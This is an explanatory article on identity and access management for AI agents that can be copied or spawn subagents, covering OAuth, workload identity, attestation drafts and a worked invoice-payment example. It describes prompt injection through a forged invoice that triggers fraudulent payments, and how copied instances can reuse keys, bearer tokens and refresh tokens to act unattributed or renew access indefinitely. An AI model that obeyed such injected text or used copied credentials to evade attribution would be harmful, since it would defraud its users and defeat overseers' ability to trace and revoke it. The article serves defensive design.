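# Identity and access management for AI agents that copy and spawn themselves

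## What access systems assume, and what changes when an agent can be copied

Identity and access management (IAM) controls who may do what in a computer system and records who did it. For example, it checks an employee's identity when she logs in, lets her open a file that her colleagues cannot open, and records her access in a log. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) divides IAM into identity management, access control and credential management. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that someone uses to prove who they are.

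Engineers built identity and access management (IAM) for people with accounts and for programs that do the same thing every day. An AI agent fits neither description. It is software that uses a language model to choose the next step toward a goal and then carries out that step, such as querying a database or sending a payment. It is also easy to copy. The model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and an operator can start forty sessions from the same weights in moments, each working for a different person. Some of those sessions may start sessions of their own.

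An *instance* is one running session or task of an agent, with its own context. A *copy* is another instance that starts from the same weights and configuration, or from the saved state of a running instance. A *subagent* is an instance that another instance started to do part of its task. The *agent platform* is the service that starts, runs and stops instances.

### Accounts, roles and keys

A *principal* is a person, organisation or program that an access system recognises and can grant rights to. Most principals have an account. *Authentication* verifies that a request comes from the principal it names, and *authorization* determines what that principal may do. When an employee types the right password, the system authenticates her. It then checks whether she is authorized to open the payroll file. People authenticate with something they know (a password), something they have (a phone)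 or something they are (a fingerprint).

Administrators usually attach rights to *roles*, such as "accounts clerk", and assign people to roles so that they don't have to list each employee's rights separately. Programs need access too. A nightly backup job has to read the files it backs up, so it gets a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The program often identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string that it sends with every request to another program's interface.

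API keys are convenient but weak. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an API key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can use it. Fisher and Galluzzo treat accountability as a core tenet of IAM. The system checks both who is acting and what they may do, so that somebody can answer for the action afterwards. When ten programs share a key, the key can't identify which of them made a request, so accountability is lost even if every request is legitimate.

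### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is the standard for letting a program use a person's account on another service without giving it the password. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines the established version. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt were still revising its successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026), in September 2026, but agents already depend on it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that the developers of the Model Context Protocol, the leading way of connecting language models to outside tools, chose OAuth 2.1 for authorization.

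An example from the IETF's 2021 draft of OAuth 2.1 (the IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the internet's technical standards) shows the four parties. A woman keeps her photos at a photo-sharing service and wants a printing service to print some of them. She is the *resource owner*. The printing service is the *client*. The photo-sharing service runs the *resource server*, which holds the photos, and it trusts an *authorization server*, which issues the passes. Oracle's diagram of the process has six messages, and in the usual web version they go like this:

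1. The printing service asks the owner for access, by sending her browser to the authorization server.
2. She logs in there, sees what the printing service wants and agrees. The printing service receives an authorization grant, typically a code that works once.
3. The printing service passes this grant to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server returns an *access token*, a short-lived digital pass that states what its holder may do, and often for whom.
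5. The printing service sends the token to the photo-sharing service along with its request.
6. The photo-sharing service checks the token and sends the photos.

The printing service never receives the password, and the token gives it access to the photos but not to the rest of the account. Many access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them. A *sender-constrained token* works only with a secret key held by the program it was issued to, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

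OAuth also has a grant for programs that act for themselves rather than for a user. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, applies this distinction to agents by giving each one two separate sets of rights, its own and those it exercises on behalf of someone else.

A late IETF draft of OAuth 2.0 defines a client as an application that makes requests on the resource owner's behalf and with her authorization. The definition applies however the application works inside, so forty running copies of the printing service are one client. This is sensible for a printing service, because it doesn't matter which copy fetched the photos. South observes that an agent calling an outside service is essentially a client application too, and an agent platform often registers as a single client for everything it runs.

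### Four assumptions

According to the Coalition for Secure AI, traditional IAM assumes long-lived principals, coarse roles and a single check at login that holds for the whole session. Those assumptions rest on four more specific ones, which agents challenge to different degrees.

Access systems assume that each account belongs to one actor who can answer for what it does. People have always broken this rule by sharing passwords, and Fisher and Galluzzo report that handing personal and company credentials to agents has quickly become common. Companies have also broken it with programs, mostly without harm. A web shop can run forty identical copies of its checkout program under one service account because every copy does the same thing with the same input. If something goes wrong, the team that wrote the program is responsible, and nobody needs to know which copy was running. Agents are different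 because forty instances with the same weights can each have a different context. One may have read a forged invoice that the other 39 never saw, and if they share an account, the log won't distinguish its next action from theirs.

Access systems assume that accounts appear slowly. A new employee gets one because a manager asked for it, and someone reviews it periodically. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a catalogue of the risks of machine identities, notes that these reviews depend on attestations from managers and employees, which leaves agents' access unreviewed, and that agents' accounts often outlive the projects they served. A subagent that exists for two minutes can start and finish between reviews. Speed is the easiest of these problems to solve, however. Cloud platforms have started and stopped short-lived programs for years, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent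 Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists SCIM, an existing standard that automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems.

Access systems assume that whoever sets a program's rights knows what the program will do. The rule of *least privilege*, which is to grant what a task needs and no more, depends on this knowledge. It is easy to follow for a backup job, which reads certain folders and writes to a certain disk. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to follow it for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. South traces part of the difficulty to the instructions. Ordinary software receives clicks and completed forms, which show fairly exactly what the user wanted. An agent may receive a long email thread, or a scanned invoice with a spoken command, and has to infer from that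 how far its authority goes. An attacker can also redirect the agent by planting text in such material, which is known as *prompt injection*. Fisher and Galluzzo add that even an agent with strictly limited rights may exploit a vulnerability, or pick up a forgotten credential, on the way to its goal. Ordinary access control relies more on the assumption that a program's behavior is known in advance than on the other three assumptions. There is no obvious repair for it within IAM itself, since even a perfect record of who is acting does not let an administrator predict what that actor will do next.

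*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 standards, papers and industry documents, finds that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person who consents on the spot and a single hop of delegation, from that person to one program. The photo example fits both assumptions, since the owner is at her screen, she agrees once, and one client goes to one resource server. But agents often act hours after the user has left, and pass work on to other agents. South also describes an agent in a team's chat channel, where people with different permissions share one agent and one context. OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, and in October 2025 South found no popular protocol that supported shared agents.

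Experts disagree about how much of IAM must be replaced. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity infrastructure for agents needs to be designed from first principles. The Coalition for Secure AI wants to extend existing systems and keep them as the primary control plane, and Fisher and Galluzzo think many of the problems are decades old and that established standards already partly address them. NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The dispute looks less stark when each assumption is considered separately. Organisations create accounts slowly out of habit, and they can change this with tools they own. Administrators relied on programs behaving predictably, which access systems never ensured.

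### Four things called an agent's identity

Some of the disagreement is about words. "The agent's identity" can mean at least four things, and Otsuka and colleagues separate them.

The *model* is the trained artefact: the weights, the architecture that uses them, and the record of the training. Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity even if they behave differently. The *configured agent* is a model with a particular system prompt (the standing instructions from its operator), a persona, a set of tools and some credentials. All of these can change, and Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level, because an attacker can subvert the prompt or steal the credentials without touching the weights. The *workload* is a single execution, a process or container running on a particular machine. *Delegated authority* is what a person or organisation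 has allowed the agent to do for them. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that it is a different sort of thing from the other three, since a model, a configured agent or a workload can each carry it.

These definitions settle most of what happens when someone reuses weights, copies an instance or spawns a subagent.

| Kind of identity | Two products share weights | Someone copies an instance | An instance spawns a subagent |
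|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same | Same, unless the subagent runs on another model |
| Configured agent | Different | Same | Usually different: new instructions, often fewer tools |
| Workload | Different | New process, though it may present the old credential | New if the subagent has its own process; otherwise the parent's |
| Delegated authority | Different | Nobody has granted any to the copy, but a copied bearer token still works | Same person at the source; the scope ought to be narrower |

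A copy made from an agent's saved state is a new process that no one has authorized to do anything. But if the saved state included a key or a bearer token, the copy can use it, and a server cannot tell the copy from the original. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware. This is true when an attacker or a careless operator copies the key along with everything else, but it is too strong for the everyday case, in which a platform gives each new process its own key and can tell its processes apart.

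Some platforms run a subagent as a separate process, while others run it inside its parent's process as another conversation with the same model. When the two share a process, the infrastructure treats them as one workload even though the platform treats them as two instances, so any identifier for each instance has to come from the platform.

Keeping the four apart also resolves an apparent contradiction in the Coalition for Secure AI's advice. It recommends that an agent have a unique, persistent identity throughout its lifecycle, and also that each runtime instance have its own identity. Both recommendations are reasonable if the persistent identity belongs to the configured agent and the short-lived one to the workload. An organisation that issues only the persistent identity can tell which product acted, but not which of its forty instances.

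### How organisations identify agents today

Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 percent treat agents as independent principals. Both figures come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. Gravitee (2026) describes a poll of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents as part of that report. According to another Gravitee press release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, Opinion Matters conducted the poll in December 2025, questioning 500 people in the United States and 250 in Britain at banks and other firms with at least 250 employees. Gravitee's announcement of the poll contains neither percentage, so the poll is only the probable source of the figures.

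*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices for cloud computing, ran the survey in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. When asked what identity an agent uses, 52 percent of respondents named an application or workload identity, 43 percent a shared or generic service account, 36 percent a dedicated identity for the agent and 31 percent the identity of a human user. Another 12 percent were unsure. The answers add up to more than 100 percent because many organisations use several methods. Only 18 percent said that an agent's access typically depends on the agent's own permissions, while 23 percent said it follows the permissions of the person making the request.

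In the survey, 32 percent of organisations said they could distinguish "very clearly" between what people did and what agents did. The survey's best-known figure, from its summary, is the other 68 percent, described as unable to distinguish clearly, though many of them may do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, although only 25 percent agreed strongly.

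A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey for the identity vendor Strata had at least 285 respondents, according to Strata (2026). Strata reports that when asked how their agents authenticate, 44 percent cited static API keys, 43 percent usernames and passwords, and 35 percent shared service accounts, though the figure for API keys may include organisations that only plan to use them. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 21 percent keep a real-time inventory of their agents.

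All of these surveys had sponsors with something to sell, and their questions differ too much for the percentages to be compared closely. For example, a static API key need not be a shared one. Still, the figures for shared keys and shared accounts range from 35 to 46 percent, and those for agents with their own identity from 22 to 36 percent. Shared credentials are therefore common, and giving each agent a separate identity is a minority practice. These figures don't show how individual instances are identified. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of NHI and AI Security Survey Report*, most respondents picked service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots when asked what constitutes an AI identity. A respondent who ticks "dedicated identity" may well mean one name for a configured agent that runs in hundreds of copies.

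Otsuka and colleagues cite a ratio of 144 non-human identities to every human one in company systems, from a July 2025 analysis of 27 million such identities by the security firm Entro. Non-human identities include service accounts and keys of every kind, so the ratio measures the larger population that agents are joining and is a poor guide to the number of agents.

### Forty instances and one client

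Suppose a company uses agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. Its invoice platform is one OAuth client with 40 running instances, all using the same weights. Alice, who works in accounts, may approve payments totalling up to 5,000 euros a day, while Bob may only read invoices. Alice's instance has spawned three subagents: a reader that extracts the details from each invoice, a checker that compares them with the orders, and a payer that submits the payment. Four of the 40 instances therefore act for Alice, and the rest act for other people, including Bob.

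An instance uses two kinds of short-lived credential. A *signed assertion* states who or what is making a request and carries a digital signature that other systems can check. An access token, as in the photo example, is the pass that the payment system and the invoice archive accept. Each lasts five minutes, after which the instance needs a new one.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes a failure in which a prompt injection leads an invoice agent with broad write access to financial systems to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account. In Alice's company, the forged text might arrive in an invoice that the reader opens and reach the payer two steps later. If all 40 instances used one service account, the payment system's log would show the invoice platform paying a supplier, as it does every day. The account would also need every right that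 any user needs, including payment approval, so an instance working for Bob, who has read-only access, could make payments. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone gets it to use authority they don't have themselves.

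## Naming an instance and proving which one it is

To tell Alice's instance from Bob's, the company has to name something smaller than the platform. It also has to make the names hard to fake, since a name is only a string of characters that any program can send.

### What to put a name on

An administrator could name the model, the platform or any of several smaller units. An *agent type* is a configured agent, such as "the payer". A *persistent agent* is one that an organisation keeps for a long time. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms whose customers create an agent for each chat channel, code repository or pipeline, and sometimes keep it for weeks or months. A *replica* is one of several interchangeable processes that share the work. The choice affects what the administrator sees in a log, what she can write a rule about, and how much she has to stop when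 something goes wrong.

| Unit with a name | What she can see | What she can permit | What she can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which weights were in use | Sensitive actions only for approved models | Every agent that uses the model |
| Platform | That the invoice platform acted | One set of rights for all users' work | All 40 instances |
| Agent type | That a payer acted, and not a reader | Rights that suit the job | Every payer, whoever it works for |
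| Persistent agent | The history of one long-lived agent | Rights that suit one team or project | That agent and all its sessions |
| Replica | Which process sent the request | Little of use, since replicas are interchangeable | One process and every session in it |
| Single session | Which task the action belonged to | Rights for that task | That task alone |

Session names allow the most precise logging and the least disruptive shutdown, but they are a poor basis for rules because nobody can write a policy by hand for a two-minute session that hasn't started yet. The administrator would do better to write her rules for the payer type and use the session name for logging and shutdown, so each request has to carry both the type and the session name. The replica's name helps her least, because one replica may serve Alice's session and Bob's at the same time, and a session may move to another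 replica halfway through its task.

### Names for workloads

Cloud platforms have named their running programs for years. A common system is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives a running program, or *workload*, a name such as `spiffe://company.example/invoices/payer`. Here `company.example` names the *trust domain*, the group of systems that rely on one issuing authority, and `/invoices/payer` is a path the operator chooses. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is writing a more general standard, in which a SPIFFE name is one permitted form.

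A program that has just started has no password, so something outside it has to identify it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infrastructure does this. It collects facts about the program, such as where it is running and which software it contains, and compares them with the operator's policy. If they match, the infrastructure issues a short-lived credential that ties the program's name to a cryptographic key. It can repeat the check at each renewal. An attacker who knows only the name can't get a credential, because the attacker's own program fails the check.

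The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is usually called AIMS, after the "Agent Identity Management System" it describes. Its authors include engineers from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. AIMS treats an agent as a kind of workload and requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE name. By 9 September 2026 the WIMSE group had adopted the July version and replaced it with a working-group draft. The text is now the group's common starting point, but it is still some way from being a standard.

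According to the IETF minutes of the July 2026 meeting, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage, saying it conflated definitions, and another doubted that an agent with only a client ID and a secret is a workload. The documents AIMS builds on were also unfinished. The workload credentials draft was in its last call for comments within the group, and editors were requesting one for the identifier and architecture drafts.

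A workload's name does not by itself distinguish its instances. The WIMSE architecture, as Carleton cites it, defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. Common set-ups on Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running programs in containers, build the SPIFFE name from a service account. If the invoice platform runs its 40 sessions in five replicas under one service account, all five have the same name. Replicas on different machines may have different keys, but a log or access rule based on names cannot distinguish them.

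An operator can add a session to the path, as in `spiffe://company.example/invoices/payer/inv-017`, and issue a credential for it. AIMS allows this but doesn't clearly require it. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that alternates between a language model and tools until it reaches a stopping condition, which could describe either a single task or a service that runs all day. A company could therefore comply with AIMS whether it names every session or only its product.

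### How a key ties a token to its holder

The secret key behind a sender-constrained token is half of a *key pair*: a private key that signs messages, and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. OAuth's usual method for web requests, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), goes like this:

1. The instance creates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
2. When it requests an access token, it sends the public key and a short message signed with the private key.
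3. The authorization server checks the signature and writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
4. For each request to the payment system, the instance signs a new message that contains the type and address of the request, the time and a unique number.
5. The payment system checks the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token, and refuses messages that are old or that it has already received.

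A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot complete the fourth step. Mutual TLS gives similar protection to a connection by making both sides prove they hold a private key before they exchange any data. Kasselman and colleagues point out that proxies and gateways often end one encrypted connection and open another, and the proof doesn't carry over to the new connection. A signed message keeps its proof when it passes through a proxy or gateway, but someone who intercepts it may be able to reuse it in another context, so it needs a short lifetime, a unique number and a named recipient.

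In all of these methods, the signature shows only that the sender could use the key. At the July WIMSE meeting, according to the IETF minutes, Karthik Rampalli described subagents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so that a service attributes every request to the parent. An attendee wondered how they could share a credential that requires proof of possession. If Alice's reader, checker and payer run in one process, for example, all three can sign with that process's key, and the payment system receives valid proofs from any of them.

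### A name for every instance

OAuth's designers faced a milder version of this problem before there were agents. Richer (2010) proposed two extra parameters to distinguish several copies of one client that the same user had authorized, mainly to make the user's experience clearer. In a later debate about automatic client registration, which became a standard in 2015, Derek Atkins, then a chair of the OAuth working group, preferred to give every instance its own client ID and a locally stored secret. That suits an app that stays on a phone for years, but with sessions that last two minutes, it would fill the authorization server's register with clients no longer in use.

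In *Client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness identifies the running instance in the token, as the actor using the client, instead of changing the register. Without this, a company may know that an agent acted for Alice but not which instance it was, and so not know whether to revoke one instance or disable the whole client.

In *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an *agent attester* identifies each instance and issues a signed assertion about it. The attester is typically the platform's control plane, the part that starts, supervises and stops instances. The assertion has one required field, `agent_instance_id`, and three optional ones: `agent_platform` for the software that runs the agent, `agent_model` for its main model, and `agent_runtime` for evidence about the machine or protected environment. The authorization server checks the assertion and copies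 the instance's identifier into the access token.

The token for Alice's main instance, without its technical notation, would contain:

```
user      alice@company.example
client    invoice-platform
scope     read invoices, submit payments
actor     https://attester.company.example/instances/inv-017
key       fingerprint of inv-017's public key
expires   09:05
```

An ordinary token for the same job might have everything except the actor and the key. The actor lets the payment system rate-limit or report `inv-017` without affecting the other 39 instances. When a platform registered for the profile requests a new grant without an assertion, the authorization server must also refuse, unless it has agreed to an exception in advance. Otherwise an instance could avoid attribution by omitting the assertion and receiving a token that names only the platform.

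McGuinness requires the identifier to be unique among all the instances that the attester serves and to stay the same for as long as the instance exists. The attester must not give it to another instance while it is active or an auditor may still need it, and must not derive it from a key. Good practice is to change keys regularly, and if the name were a key's fingerprint, each change would make the instance appear in the logs as a new one, and any limits attached to the old name would lapse. A fingerprint is convenient because it is already in the token and nobody has to issue it, but an auditor can't look it up, whereas the attester can trace `inv-017` to a session.

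These rules depend on the attester's honesty and care. An authorization server can verify the attester's signature on the assertion, but not that the attester used `inv-017` only once. If a lazy operator issues one identifier to a pool of 40 instances, every signature is still valid, but the company again has a shared account. McGuinness acknowledges this and advises platforms to rely only on attesters whose practices they have audited. The model field has a similar weakness. A platform is supposed to issue a new assertion when it upgrades a running session to another model, but the authorization server can't detect when it doesn't.

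The identifier also reduces privacy, because a service can use it to link every request that an instance makes. McGuinness therefore recommends that an instance last no longer than its task or session, and that its identifier not become a permanent pseudonym for the user.

The profile is the first version of a personal draft, dated 4 July 2026, and it expires on 5 January 2027 unless McGuinness renews it. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the general mechanism the profile relies on, but a successor draft has already replaced that document. The field names and some of the steps are likely to change.

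### Names without keys of their own

Entra is Microsoft's identity service for organisations, and its Agent ID feature creates agent identities from a *blueprint*. According to Microsoft's documentation, a blueprint is both a template and a special kind of identity that can do nothing in a customer's directory except create and remove agent identities. An organisation can create many agents of one type from a blueprint, apply a policy to all of them at once, and stop them all by disabling the blueprint. The blueprint also holds the credentials that Entra uses to authenticate its agents' requests for access tokens.

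The same documentation describes each agent as having "its own identity, credentials, and permissions", which is hard to reconcile with credentials that belong to the blueprint. Most likely, each agent has its own name and can receive its own tokens, but the whole family shares the secret used to obtain them. In the invoice company, the Berlin payer and the Madrid payer would appear in the log as two identities, but one set of credentials could obtain tokens for either.

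Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic, says that the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use. If the invoice company's staff create 30 agents in a week, the payment system's administrator won't issue 30 sets of credentials. Carleton concludes that agents don't get their own credentials in practice, and that all of a customer's agents end up sharing one set. This is a little too strong, since a minority in Baron's survey did report a dedicated identity for the agent, but the obstacle is plausible.

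Carleton removes that step. An administrator tells the service's authorization server once that it may trust an *issuer*, the part of the agent platform that signs statements for this one customer. The authorization server fetches the issuer's public keys from a published address, so nobody has to hand over a secret. Whenever an agent needs access, the platform signs an assertion containing the agent's identifier and some of its properties, such as its name and group. The agent exchanges this assertion for an access token. The authorization server must accept an identifier it has never seen before if a trusted issuer signed the assertion. The service translates the agent's properties into its own permissions, which determine what the agent may do.

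The identifier is meant to be meaningless to the service, and Carleton does not allow services to look for patterns in it. Carleton also requires the identifier to be permanent, unique within its issuer, and never reassigned. An agent can change its display name and remain the same agent. Carleton requires a separate issuer for each customer, which a proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol only recommends. If several customers shared an issuer, a service would have to read other fields correctly in every request to tell their agents apart.

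Carleton defines an "agent" as a hosted workload with its own context and configuration, which in practice often means a persistent agent, so two sessions of the same agent can have the same name. The draft covers only agents that act for themselves and leaves access on a user's behalf to future documents. It would therefore suit an agent that sorts the company's shared invoice inbox better than one that pays bills for Alice. It is an individual draft dated 3 August 2026 and expires on 4 February 2027. Carleton calls it exploratory, and most of its sections are placeholders. Carleton also notes that it does not describe a product or a position of Anthropic.

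### Does each agent need its own credential?

AIMS requires every agent to have a credential that ties its name to a key. Kasselman and colleagues consider an identifier insufficient unless somebody can verify that the communicating agent controls it, and they call static API keys an antipattern. McGuinness also gives each instance its own key. By contrast, the Entra and Carleton designs give each agent a name and have a shared authority vouch for it. Carleton presents the draft as a profile of AIMS, a narrower version for one kind of deployment, but explicitly leaves out the credential for each agent.

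Separate keys limit the damage from a theft. Suppose a forged invoice leads Alice's reader to run malicious code, which searches the process for secrets. If the code finds only the reader's key, it can act as the reader. If it finds the blueprint's credentials or the platform's signing key, it can obtain tokens as any agent in the company, and the log will list its actions under whichever agent the thief chose.

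Separate keys still depend on a shared secret. An attester has to certify that a key belongs to `inv-017`, and anyone who steals the attester's signing key can certify anything. Whether separate keys are safer therefore depends largely on which processes can reach the shared secret. If only the control plane can reach it, and agents receive only tokens that expire in minutes, a design without separate keys may be about as safe against malicious code in one agent. If every agent process loads the blueprint's credentials at startup, one compromised instance endangers all the others. Microsoft's description of blueprints allows either arrangement, so an auditor should find out which processes can read the credentials.

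Whether an agent holds a key still matters when a token leaks. Without a key, an agent can only use bearer tokens, and in Carleton's design the signed assertion is also a bearer credential, so anyone who intercepts it can exchange it for an access token. Carleton lists proof of possession as an open issue and mentions sender-constrained tokens as an option for agents that hold keys. A company that handles payments has good reason to require sender-constrained tokens, but a five-minute bearer token is probably enough for an agent that reads a public calendar.

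### Why the weights cannot hold the secret

A secret built into the model can't prove which instance is answering when the instances share weights. A model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers the software uses to choose between likely words. All 40 instances have the same weights, so a password hidden there would be the same for all of them and could at most show which model was answering. An operator could train a different password into each instance, at some expense, but anyone who copied those weights would copy the password too.

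Each instance receives different input, so an operator could put a separate password in each one's context. However, an attacker could use a prompt injection to trick the model into revealing the password. The password would also be included in every saved state and every copy made from it. A secret that distinguishes copies therefore has to be stored where the copying process doesn't reach, such as in a separate key-storage program or a security chip.

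Kasselman and colleagues propose a similar rule because of the danger of prompt injection. AIMS forbids the language model access to the agent's credentials or credentials for its tools. The model requests an action in words or structured text, such as "pay invoice 318", and ordinary software attaches the token and signs the request. Songbo Bu (2026), in a WIMSE mailing list reply to a review of the draft, favours clearly separating the planner that uses natural language from the component that uses credentials. Even if an attacker confuses the planner, the component that uses credentials still has a narrower job and its own policy to enforce.

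This protects the key better than the money, because an attacker who cannot extract Alice's key may still persuade the model to request a payment, and the signing component will sign it if the request is within policy. McGuinness states that a verified identity records which instance acted but does not make the action safe.

### Who vouches for an instance

Attestation is evidence, from a trusted party or from hardware, about which program is running and where. McGuinness distinguishes three tiers of attestation by who provides the evidence.

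In *platform self-attestation*, the evidence about an instance comes from the internal records of the platform's own control plane. It is sound only if an agent cannot tamper with the control plane. This tier suits Alice's company, where one department runs the platform and another runs the payment system. An outside supplier has less reason to accept the evidence, particularly for claims about the model. The platform's report that `inv-017` runs an approved model is a statement about itself, and McGuinness forbids services to treat it as independently verified.

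In *hardware-rooted attestation*, a processor with a protected area measures the software loaded into it and signs the result, so a service can check the software without trusting the operator's word. The measurement doesn't show whether a conversation belongs to Alice or Bob, and it is the same for two identical copies of the program, so the control plane usually still has to connect the measured program to a user and a task. Hardware helps more with the problem of copying, because it can create a private key that never leaves the chip.

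In *independent attestation*, someone other than the platform's operator vouches for the instance. McGuinness gives the example of a company that attests the instances it runs on another firm's platform. The company may know better than the operator which of its own departments an agent works for, though it may know less about the machine the agent runs on.

Attesters in each tier vouch for different facts, so the tiers do not form a simple ranking, and an organisation can combine them. McGuinness leaves the tier out of the standard fields because the authorization server's operator decides which tier an attester belongs to, and a standard field would make that judgment look as authoritative as the attested facts. Kasselman and colleagues are even less prescriptive in AIMS, where they list hardware evidence, software measurements, platform records and operators' own assertions as possible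 signals but require no particular one.

The choice of attester matters as much as the tier. The profile has two ways of delivering the evidence. In one, the platform publishes a list of the attesters that may vouch for its instances, and the authorization server accepts only those. In the other, the authorization server's operator decides which attesters to trust, and a mistake could let a stranger create instances in the platform's name. McGuinness recommends the published list for platforms that want direct control over who can vouch for their instances.

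### Alice's instance, copied mid-task

Suppose `inv-017` receives a signed assertion at 9:00 and immediately exchanges it for an access token. At 9:02, while `inv-017` is working on a disputed invoice for 1,200 euros, the platform saves the instance's state and starts a second process from it, so the two can try different ways to resolve the dispute. The saved state includes Alice's instructions, the invoice, the token and, because of careless design, the private key. No draft includes this case, but McGuinness's rules settle most of it.

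Two instances are now running, so each needs its own identifier. The original can remain `inv-017`, and the copy can become `inv-041`, with a new key, assertion and token. The platform should delete the old key and token from the copy before it resumes work, or `inv-041` could still act as `inv-017`. The original should also get a new key, because the old one has been in a file that other people or programs may have read. It can keep its name because the identifier does not come from the key.

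The two processes have the same memories up to 9:02, including the memory of being `inv-017`, so nothing inside them shows which is the original. The platform has to decide from its own record of which process it started and when. It should store that record, because the profile has no field for the time of copying. An auditor who asks why `inv-041` trusted a certain supplier may find the reason in something `inv-017` read at 8:55.

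Copying for other purposes leads to different answers:

| What the platform does | Identifier | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the instance to another machine and stops the old process | Stays `inv-017` | New |
| Runs a copy alongside the original | `inv-017` for the original, `inv-041` for the copy | New for the copy, and for the original if the saved state contained its key |
| Restarts from the 9:02 state after a crash at 9:30 | Preferably a new one, with a recorded link to `inv-017` | New |

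McGuinness gives the first row as an example. The last row is open to interpretation, because an instance can be a session, a task or a running process, and a restarted session is arguably still the same session. A new identifier seems safer because the restarted instance has no memory of what happened between 9:02 and 9:30. If the log used one name for the original and restarted instances, an investigator would attribute 28 minutes of payments to an instance whose context has no record of them.

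Now suppose the platform reissues nothing. Both processes send the payment system the same token and sign their messages with the same key. The check for repeated messages doesn't help, since each process puts a new unique number in every message. If both decide to pay the disputed invoice, the log shows `inv-017` paying 1,200 euros twice within a few seconds, and an administrator would probably take the second payment for a retry after a network error. A suspicious administrator might notice requests from two network addresses, but nothing in the credentials would reveal a second instance.

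How long this can continue depends on whether `inv-017` had already used the 9:00 assertion when the platform made the copy. The copied token expires at 9:05, three minutes after the copy began. The copy cannot exchange the assertion for another token, because the authorization server records used assertions and refuses a second use. If the platform had made the copy before `inv-017` used the assertion, either process could have exchanged it as late as 9:05 for a token that lasts until 9:10.

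A *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens, can extend the problem well beyond that. McGuinness ties the refresh token to the key, but the copy has that key too. The profile also permits a refresh without a new assertion, so a copy with the key and the refresh token could keep renewing its access until the refresh token expires. The authorization server's operator can prevent this by requiring a new assertion at every refresh. The operator can also have the server replace the refresh token at each use. The process that refreshes second then presents an outdated token, which reveals the duplication. Carleton forbids refresh tokens, so a copied credential lasts only minutes, but the platform will keep signing assertions for both processes if it mistakes them for one agent.

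The attester can undo all of these precautions if it gives a new assertion to any process that signs with the old key, because the copy can then renew its identity indefinitely. It should renew assertions only for the process that the control plane started.

The cleanest remedy is never to put the key in the saved state. A signing program outside the copied process would do this and would also fit the AIMS rule about keeping credentials away from the language model. A security chip is stronger because it signs on request and never releases the key, so a copy on another machine has no key to sign with. A copy on the same machine might still be able to use the chip unless the operator restricts the key to one process.

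### Local agents and copies outside anyone's control

Many agents, such as command-line programming assistants, run on a user's own computer, where the platform neither starts the process nor controls the machine. McGuinness adapts the profile to this case by having the agent create a key on the computer and log in to the platform, usually with the user's account. The platform then issues an assertion for that session and key.

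The assertion proves less than it would for an instance in a data centre. The platform confirms that it opened a session for an authenticated account and tied that session to a key. It doesn't confirm that the computer is secure, and malware there may be reading the agent's memory. A program that steals the key and a current assertion can act as the instance until they expire. Someone who steals Alice's login for the platform can do more, because the platform will issue new instances in her name for keys that the thief controls. McGuinness recommends storing keys in the computer's protected key store if it has one, keeping assertions short-lived, logging every one the attester issues, and limiting how many each account can request.

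Someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can start any number of copies on rented machines without involving an attester or telling anyone, and no access system can count or name those copies. A service can only decide which programs to admit. The weights contain none of Alice's credentials, so a copy of the same model run by a stranger has no more access to her company's payment system than any other unknown program.

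The stranger could set up an attester and have it sign any assertion, including a false claim about the model. Some authorization servers let unknown clients register automatically and name their own attesters. According to McGuinness, this gives the stranger no power over other clients, because the attester can vouch only for instances of the stranger's own client. But it does give the authorization server a source of identities that nobody has vetted. McGuinness expects operators to respond by listing the attesters they recognise and ignoring the rest. That is workable, but it disadvantages small operators and people who run open models at home, who have to persuade each service to add them to its list.

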